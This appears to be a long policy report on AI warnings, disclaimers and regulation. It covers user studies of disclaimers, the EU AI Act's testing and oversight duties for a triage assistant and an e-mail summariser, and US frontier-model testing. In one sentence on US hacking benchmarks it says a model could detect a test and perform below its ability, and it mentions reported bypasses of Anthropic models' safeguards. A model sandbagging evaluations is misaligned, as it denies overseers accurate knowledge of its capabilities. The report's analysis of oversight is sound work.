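*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own general disclaimer with 186 medical students. The students read three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, they read advice, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the disclaimer and 15.9% of the time with it.

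These students were already sceptical. They gave the advice about half the weight that people in similar experiments usually give an adviser, so the disclaimer couldn't lower their trust much further. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, which means the disclaimer could have halved or doubled the odds of following the advice.

A good warning should make people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both effects in 400 people, who answered two law-school logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about as often as it was right, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, some saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red,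 and some saw the reasoning without the final answer.

The reminder made people better at telling good advice from bad on the logic questions, but not on the jars. The other two changes mostly made people rely on the AI less, whether or not it was right. On the logic questions, participants were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always picked the better of the two answers, and none of the changes significantly improved their final accuracy. Bo and colleagues warn that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect as users get used to it. Their participants answered only four questions, so the experiment couldn't detect this.

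More detailed confidence signals have not done better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and gave them AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no scores, a second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

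People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no scores (73% against 67%). People who saw scores for each step checked less, clicking a source link on 32% of questions instead of 56%. Accuracy was 66% without any scores and between 62% and 65% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A confidence signal meant to make people careful can therefore reassure them instead. Wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal version was less effective.

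Data from real conversations suggest that giving users something to check matters more than hedging. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. The ratio of users who asked for evidence to users who simply carried on was 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty than after other answers, and 73% higher after answers with a web address than after those without one. These are correlations, and people who care about evidence may ask questions that tend to produce links. Although 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, only about 1.5% included a source that users could open.

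Some people even take a disclaimer as a reason for trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), Todkar, a school student, reports that some of 52 survey participants saw it as a sign of honesty. The survey is weak evidence on how much disclaimers matter, because participants who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as those who saw one in a banner (3.26). This illustrates Ruiter and Kok's point about asking people instead of watching them.

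### Labels for people who receive AI output

A warning shown to users doesn't reach the people they send the output to. Lawmakers have proposed labelling AI-written content to inform those recipients. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The argument had a label saying an expert AI wrote it, a label saying a human expert wrote it, or no label.

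The arguments raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Although 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, they were about as persuaded as those who saw no label. The difference was 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label probably didn't lower support by more than about 2 points. It also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The label called the AI an "expert", which may have offset some distrust. Other research has had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, includes experiments in which people found the same argument less persuasive when they thought an AI had written it.

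An AI label isn't a reliable defence against a misleading message, but it may still be worth having because people may want to know whether a person wrote to them.

### Disclaimers in medical answers

Companies may also stop giving warnings. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often language models released between 2022 and 2025 stated that they were not medical professionals when answering 500 medical questions. The share of answers with this disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025. Disclaimers were also badly targeted, appearing across all years in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% about the safety of medicines.

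The decline is real but smaller than the two figures suggest. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in 2024 Gemini 1.5 Flash still included a disclaimer 57% of the time. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. They also used the models through interfaces meant for developers, so they wouldn't have seen a fixed notice on a chatbot's web page.

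*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test, with 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Only 11% of the answers included a disclaimer that the model was unqualified, but 85% recommended seeing a professional. (An AI judge counted these. In a sample that people also checked, they put the share recommending a professional at 74%.) There was no clear trend from older to newer models. Twenty-one models gave the disclaimer less than 2% of the time, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it 91% of the time. The questions were different from those in the 2025 study, so the 11% doesn't show that disclaimers have come back.

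Advice to see a doctor is arguably the better warning because it tells the reader what to do, though neither study measured whether readers followed it. The variation between models is still a reason not to leave warnings to companies. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who thinks that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use the product more.

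### Two warnings for the e-mail summariser

A weak warning for the e-mail product would be a line at the bottom of the screen:

> AI can make mistakes. Check important information.

A better one has two parts. The first appears when the user installs the product:

> Summaries sometimes leave out or change a date, a sum of money or a cancellation. In tests, this happened in about 1 in 100 summaries. We can't prevent it completely. You can turn summaries off for any sender.

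The second appears above a summary only if the original message contains one of those details:

> Check the date before you act on this.

Under it, the product shows the sentence from the original message that contains the date.

The weak warning leaves users to work out what might be wrong and which information matters, but they can't tell that a message is important if the summary omits the important part. The better warning lists the likely errors and appears when the user is about to rely on the summary. It also shows the evidence on the screen, so checking takes a few seconds. Ordinary software can find dates and sums of money in the original, so the second part of the warning doesn't depend on the AI's confidence in its own summary.

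Suppose a user reads 20 summaries a day, or 7,300 a year, and 1% of them (73) are wrong. If every summary carries a warning, 99% of the warnings are false alarms. A user who spent 30 seconds checking each original would spend ten minutes a day on it, and might as well not use the product. Now suppose a warning appears on only 5% of summaries, and these include 60% of the errors. The user sees one warning a day, and about 44 of the 365 warnings in a year (12%) are on summaries that contain an error.

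The other 29 errors are in summaries without a warning, and users may trust those summaries more as a result. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the headlines without one. The notice at installation should therefore explain that a summary without a warning can still be wrong.

The official shouldn't assume the better warning works. The provider could randomly assign users to one of the two warnings, plant errors in some practice messages, and count how many people open the original and notice the error. If 20% notice with the weak warning and 30% with the better one, about 300 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The provider should repeat the test after a few months of use, because the warning's effect may fade.

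### The limits of informed choice

Warnings can shift responsibility from the company to the user. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* that the federal law on cigarette labels blocked some claims that a manufacturer should have given clearer warnings, which gave manufacturers a partial defence based on a label meant to protect smokers. A regulator that requires an AI warning should therefore specify that displaying it doesn't excuse a provider from fixing faults it could reasonably fix.

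The user's consent also doesn't cover anyone else. If a landlord's summariser drops the line in which a tenant reports a gas leak, the tenant may be hurt without having seen the warning. Warning the tenant too wouldn't help much, since the tenant can't choose how the landlord reads e-mail. If such cases are common, the product needs a technical fix or should move to the higher tier.

People in distress often can't weigh a risk, and young children can't read a label. A warning on the box of a talking toy is meant for a parent, who may be in another room when the toy says something harmful. Rather than relying on labels in such cases, the Hazardous Substances Act has since 1966 banned toys that contain an accessible hazardous substance, and it lets the regulator ban a household product if no label could make it safe enough. Stanovsky and colleagues borrow the Act's labels for their lower tier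 but not its bans.

### Design limits and age limits

Engineers generally try to remove a hazard or put a guard around it before they rely on a warning. The e-mail provider could use ordinary software to copy dates and sums of money from the original message, so that the AI can't change them. It could also show messages from hospitals, banks and courts in full instead of summarising them. These limits protect users who never read warnings, and they don't become less effective over time. They also protect some third parties, though the tenant would be safer only if the software also recognised reports of danger and showed them in full.

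Design limits prevent only the failures they cover, and a provider that doesn't know why its model fails can't design out every failure. The warning should tell users about the errors that remain, such as a summary that makes a polite refusal sound like agreement. The official should ask the provider to list the known kinds of error and explain why it couldn't prevent the ones it leaves to a warning.

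An age limit suits products whose main danger is to people too young to judge it. For example, US law has prohibited the sale of cigarettes to anyone under 21 since 2019. Companion chatbots are the obvious case in AI, and Character.AI has banned minors from open-ended chats. Such a ban works only if the company can tell who is a minor, but a 13-year-old can type in a false date of birth. Stricter checks, such as identity documents or face scans, require adults to give up some privacy, so they are easier to justify for a romantic chatbot than for an e-mail summariser.

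## How EU rules combine testing and oversight

The EU's AI Act requires both testing and human oversight for high-risk uses, whereas the two-tier proposal would require human oversight and disregard benchmark scores. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but as of December 2026 most of its duties for high-risk systems still don't apply. An official deciding on the triage assistant now would have to rely mainly on medical-device law.

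### A delayed timetable

The duties for most high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. Under that amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

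A major reason for the delay was a lack of standards. The Act leaves the detail of its requirements to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard for the Act and were still developing the rest. The European Parliament and Council also blamed delays in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

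Products already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the December 2027 date applies to the triage assistant, a provider that supplies it to one hospital in November 2027 can go on selling the same design to other hospitals without meeting the high-risk duties. Replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change, so the exemption gives the provider a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one would make fewer mistakes. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those sold to public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

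### Classifying the triage assistant

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. It may have a use listed in Annex III, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law.

The triage assistant's regulatory route depends on how clinical its task is. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, classes software that prioritises emergency patients without performing a clinical assessment as high-risk under Annex III. But the assistant judges urgency from a nurse's notes on a patient's symptoms, which looks very much like a clinical assessment. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that, according to the draft guidelines, triage systems may qualify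 as medical devices. Under the medical-device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products, has to examine it before sale.

Oddly, this gives a more clinical product, which could do more harm, eight more months before the AI Act's duties apply to it. If a product falls under both routes, the amendment requires the provider to follow the medical-device procedure, but it contains no similar rule for the start date.

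The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to a section of the Act's product list where most of the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. Requirements for AI in these devices would then come through medical-device law. Cars are already in that section, and the July amendment moved machinery there.

#### Exemptions

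A provider can claim that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a person's assessment. The provider must document this claim and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health, so a triage product is unlikely to qualify.

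The Commission's examples draw fine distinctions. Software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is outside the triage category, but software that detects keywords to help the call-taker judge severity is high-risk. A triage assistant renamed a "note summariser" would be much closer to the second example if it still highlighted alarming symptoms. The triage company also could not easily avoid the rules by splitting the product into modules. The law firm Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as making a whole system high-risk if one module has a listed use.

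These examples are not yet final. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the legal deadline, and took comments until 23 July. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the vendor Secure Privacy.

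### Testing before sale

Article 9, on risk management, contains the provider's main testing duty. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them through design where it can, add controls for those that remain, and give deployers the information they need. The risk left after these steps must be "acceptable". The provider must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the whole Act with the July changes marked.

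The Act sets no numerical threshold for triage and doesn't specify how sure the provider must be that the system meets the threshold. Suppose the provider decides that the assistant may assign at most 5% of patients too low a triage level. In the invented test on 500 real notes, it did so for 20 patients, or 4%. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 5.8%, so the true rate could still exceed the 5% limit. At the same observed rate, the provider would need about 1,400 notes to bring the bound below 5%.

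Article 10 does more to prevent reliance on a weak benchmark. Test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and must take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. A provider would find it hard to defend using a published set of 1,000 cases with only 12 infants, and much easier to defend using a random sample of notes from the hospitals that plan to use the assistant.

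Benchmarks appear in Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of each and maintain it throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and other ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. Until standards specify how to measure accuracy, the triage provider might be tempted to declare the 92% from the published cases instead of the 83% from real notes.

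The Act also permits trials in real conditions before sale, and the July amendment extended this option to products such as medical devices. A trial can last six months and can be extended once. At 550 patients a day, the hospitals could collect about 100,000 suggestions in the first six months. But participants generally have to give informed consent, which is hard to get from people arriving at an emergency department. Medical-device law also has its own rules for clinical studies.

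### Oversight in the hospital

The European Commission's *Article 14* puts the first duty on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret the output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse any output and stop the system safely.

The same article requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and this one is right to do so, but awareness is a modest goal. The doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of AI training still followed bad advice. The provider could add a warning about over-reliance to the triage software and argue that it had met this part of the duty.

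Article 26 requires the hospitals to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must make sure that any input they control suits the system's purpose. They must also monitor the assistant, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or rights. If an Annex III use helps to make decisions about people, the hospital must tell those people about the system.

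The requirement that overseers have "authority" and "support" is useful. UnitedHealth's subsidiary, which reportedly held staff to an algorithm's predictions, would have had trouble showing that those staff had either. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) discusses fewer errors and clearer accountability as two expected benefits of human oversight. The Act does more for accountability, because a hospital has to assign particular people to oversee the AI system but doesn't have to show that they make triage more accurate.

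Guidance could fill some of these gaps. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's May draft covers only classification, and that guidance on the compliance duties is to follow. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its own *Human oversight guideline*, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. The July amendment relaxed a separate duty on all providers and deployers, who must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

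#### The two-person rule

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9% of false matches (0.3 × 0.3), but at least one will reject 19% of true ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). That is a reasonable tradeoff if a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. The benefit shrinks if both checkers trust the machine for the same reasons.

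However, EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match does the most harm.

#### Autonomous operation

Article 14 requires human oversight to match a system's risks, level of autonomy and context, which implies that some high-risk systems will act with considerable autonomy. It does not require a person to approve each output. An autonomous system like the eye-screening software IDx-DR could therefore comply if staff monitored its results and could stop it.

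Data protection law is stricter. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If such a decision uses health data, it generally requires either the person's explicit consent, which an unconscious patient can't give, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. OwnYourAI's *Regulating AI-Driven Triage*, a summary of a legal analysis, concludes that Article 22 makes fully automated triage difficult to justify. A hospital would probably need a national law to let the assistant work alone, however good the assistant's record.

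### Who checks the provider's work

Under Article 43, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. If the triage assistant were high-risk only under Annex III, its provider would check its own quality system and technical documents, sign a declaration that the product complies, and start selling. No outsider would have to see the test results before sales began, though an authority could ask for them later. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

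If the assistant is a medical device in class IIa or above, a notified body examines it, and that examination includes the AI Act's requirements. Two companies selling nearly identical software could therefore face very different scrutiny, depending on whether each product performs a "clinical assessment". Providers have an incentive to claim that theirs doesn't. An official should compare that claim with the product's behaviour, for example by checking whether it changes a patient's level when the notes mention chest pain.

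The route can also change who supervises the product. The July amendment made the Commission's AI Office responsible for many systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model they use. If the triage company trained its own such model, the AI Office would supervise the e-mail product and an Annex III version of the triage assistant, but national authorities would supervise the assistant if it were a medical device.

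### Monitoring and incident reports

Once a system is released, Article 72 requires its provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life. The Commission was going to adopt a binding template for this plan, but under the amendment it will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. The European Parliament and Council wanted to let providers adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. That flexibility may suit a small company, but it makes the records of two triage products harder to compare.

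Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The provider generally has 15 days after learning of one, or 10 if someone died. For medical devices, providers instead report most serious incidents under medical-device law, which has similar deadlines.

Incident reports would capture only a small part of the assistant's errors. At the error rates accepted in the hypothetical monitoring plan, the hospitals would assign 8,000 patients a year too low a triage level. About 100 of them would be seriously injured and 10 would die, so even perfect reporting would cover only about 1.4% of the errors. Staff may also fail to connect a death with a triage decision made hours earlier. The provider's plan therefore also has to count errors that don't lead to an incident report. Article 72 is broad enough to cover this, but it doesn't specify a sample size or an error rate at which the provider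 must act.

### The e-mail summariser

The e-mail summariser isn't high-risk, so the main rules that apply to it under the Act are the transparency requirements in Article 50. Most of that article has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. For products already on the market by August, the marking requirement took effect on 2 December 2026.

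It is unclear which summaries the marking duty covers. The Act exempts systems that don't substantially change the input or its meaning, and an accurate summary arguably doesn't. A summary that wrongly moves an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday does change the meaning, but the provider can't know in advance which summaries will contain such errors.

In either case the user learns only that an AI wrote the text. Article 50 does not require the provider to warn that summaries sometimes get dates wrong, or to report how often they do. The two-tier proposal is stronger on this point because it would require a warning about likely failures. The Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems, whose instructions must include accuracy figures and the known circumstances that may lead to harm. A hospital using such a system will therefore be entitled to information about failures that a private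 e-mail user may never get.

Other laws offer some protection. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective summariser left out a tenant's report of a gas leak and the tenant was hurt, they could seek compensation from the provider. A user who only missed a meeting because of a faulty summary probably couldn't.

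### General-purpose models

The provider of the language model behind both products may have duties of its own. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider also to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including attack testing, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Stanovsky and colleagues attribute the evaluation duty to Article 53. The duties under both articles began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

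Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers four main risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs the chapter must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. It must also evaluate its model and report to the AI Office. Benchmarks are one permitted evaluation method, alongside red teaming, human uplift studies and simulations. The chapter also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and usually for outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused.

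The Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does. It also has little bearing on triage. A model can pass every test for help with biological weapons and still give a patient with a heart attack too low an urgency level. The Act addresses this by treating the finished triage product separately from the model. If the triage company bought its model from another company, the two would need a written agreement on the information, access and help the triage company needs to meet its own duties.

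### Comparison with the two-tier proposal

| Question | Two-tier proposal | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the tier? | The use, for any deep-learning system | A list of uses and products, with exemptions |
| Do test results count in high-risk uses? | Benchmark scores don't | Yes, the provider must test against thresholds set in advance |
| What must overseers do? | Review every suggestion | Monitor the system and be able to override or stop it |
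| Can a high-risk system act alone? | No | Sometimes, but the GDPR limits automated decisions |
| What happens after release? | Audits of high-risk systems in real use | Monitoring by the provider and reports of serious incidents |
| What do users of lower-risk products learn? | How the product may fail | That they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content |
| Does it ban any uses? | No, only autonomy in high-risk uses | Yes, including social scoring and some manipulation |

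For high-risk uses, the Act's combination of testing and oversight fits the evidence better, because the proposal discards what tests can show about how often a system fails. But the proposal has a clearer rule about who must look at each decision, and it doesn't depend on unfinished standards.

### The charge that the Act relies on benchmarks

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that risk-based laws, including the AI Act, assume that agencies can create benchmarks to validate AI systems. This is mostly unfair to the Act. No article sets a passing benchmark score, and a good score doesn't exempt the provider of a high-risk system from oversight or monitoring. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, so the drafters evidently didn't expect testing to remove every risk.

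Benchmarks have a more direct legal role for general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model can count as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are high enough, and benchmarks may be used as evidence. A high score brings the provider more duties, so a mistakenly high score would usually create unnecessary work rather than get a dangerous product approved. A low score could still help a dangerous model avoid those duties.

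Article 57 requires member states to set up sandboxes, which are supervised environments for trying out new AI, and providers can choose whether to take part. The paper also wrongly describes the article as requiring high-risk systems to go through a sandbox.

The criticism is fairer as a warning about how companies will apply the Act. Stanovsky and colleagues are right that the Act describes measurement only in general terms. A provider that assesses itself, has no finished standard to follow and must declare some accuracy figure may well choose a convenient benchmark. The standards on accuracy and robustness will largely determine whether it can. The criticism will be justified if they accept a score on published questions as sufficient evidence, but much weaker if they require a fresh, representative sample and a stated margin of error.

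Legal critics disagree about whether the Act demands too much or too little. Ebers thinks its fixed categories burden harmless tools, and the July amendment partly addressed such objections. Software used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that companies can avoid duplicating work.

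In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that private standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights, would make many of the important decisions. They also doubted that self-assessment would be enough. The final Act kept both self-assessment and the role of standards bodies. For a product as dangerous as triage software, self-assessment is the more serious weakness, because the company that profits from a pass also chooses the test, the threshold and the sample. Article 43 lets the Commission require outside assessment for Annex III uses such as triage without a new law.

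## How US rules treat testing and oversight

The United States has no general AI statute. It tests the most powerful models, mainly for their ability to hack into computers, and this testing relies heavily on developers' cooperation. It also regulates particular uses of AI, such as medical software and insurance decisions, and much of this regulation is binding. An official would learn almost nothing about the triage assistant from the model tests. Under the rules on uses, the duties that apply to the assistant would depend on which hospital bought it.

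### Executive orders on powerful models

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order calling for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. It also required developers of the largest new models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

Trump's own order on testing, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dates from 2 June and is narrower and voluntary. It sets out these steps:

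1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom it selects together with the government.

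The 30-day period comes before release to partners. The order sets no waiting period before public release and states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models. Defense One (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier outline, and that the administration abandoned a stricter version after companies complained of overregulation.

A high score brings a model more scrutiny, as with the benchmarks that can identify systemic risk under the AI Act, so the main danger is a score that is too low. A score could be too low because the testers gave the model the wrong tools, or because the model detected the test and performed below its ability.

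Classifying the benchmark makes it hard for developers to train on the questions, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the questions measure hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. This would take some time, but it would add an independent check, which the Hubble mirror lacked.

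The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money for building the benchmark. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, criticised the order for still allowing companies to release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

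### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking capabilities. On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

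The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). In September the group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the lack of information (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

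The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them could help hackers and developers who want to train for the test. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the rules, because the government could publish which models the framework covers, who reviews them and what happens after a bad result without revealing any questions.

### The order against Anthropic

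The government can also act without a developer's consent. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, Anthropic disabled two models it had already released, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who wasn't a US national, including foreigners living in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice and so switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners. According to Fortune, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

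The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that it most likely rested on a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters for sales of chips to China, but never so broadly. The government was concerned about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic called these bypasses minor and common to other models.

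The episode gives developers a strong reason to cooperate with the voluntary tests. It also weakens the claim that the US approach is light, because a private letter took two products off the market. An FDA refusal at least follows published requirements that a company can prepare for, whereas an AI developer has to guess what will trigger an export order.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed another order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The same day, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with the president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

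1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force, told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

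Outside audits improve on a one-off test because they can continue while people use the model. But these auditors will start work before the companies have agreed on standards for what is being audited, and the companies choose the auditors and presumably pay them. An auditor can also confirm that a company follows its own procedures without establishing that its model is safe enough for any particular job.

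### Bills in Congress

Several bills would make testing compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. A group of senators has been negotiating a fourth, whose text was still unpublished when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described it.

| Bill | Who would test | Against what | Power to block |
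|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The conditions for a federal licence | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | The government could block dangerous models |
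| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute | A duty to design against catastrophic risks | The government could block certain models, and companies could go to court |

The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A week later, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). None of the bills had become law by early December.

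How well a power to block works depends on the evidence behind it. The SAFE draft is the most promising on this point because it would place government evaluators inside companies, and they could see unreleased models and wouldn't need the companies' business. However, Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after the bill passed.

### State laws on powerful models

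California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

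Neither law sets a passing mark or lets the state block a release. The developer writes the plan, and the state can penalize the developer for breaking it. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company covered by the strictest duties. The law's main effect is probably publicity, since journalists and researchers can compare a company's plan with its conduct.

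SB 53 would not help with triage either. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Patients who died one at a time after faulty triage suggestions wouldn't count, even if there were more than 50 of them.

### Federal agencies' own use of AI

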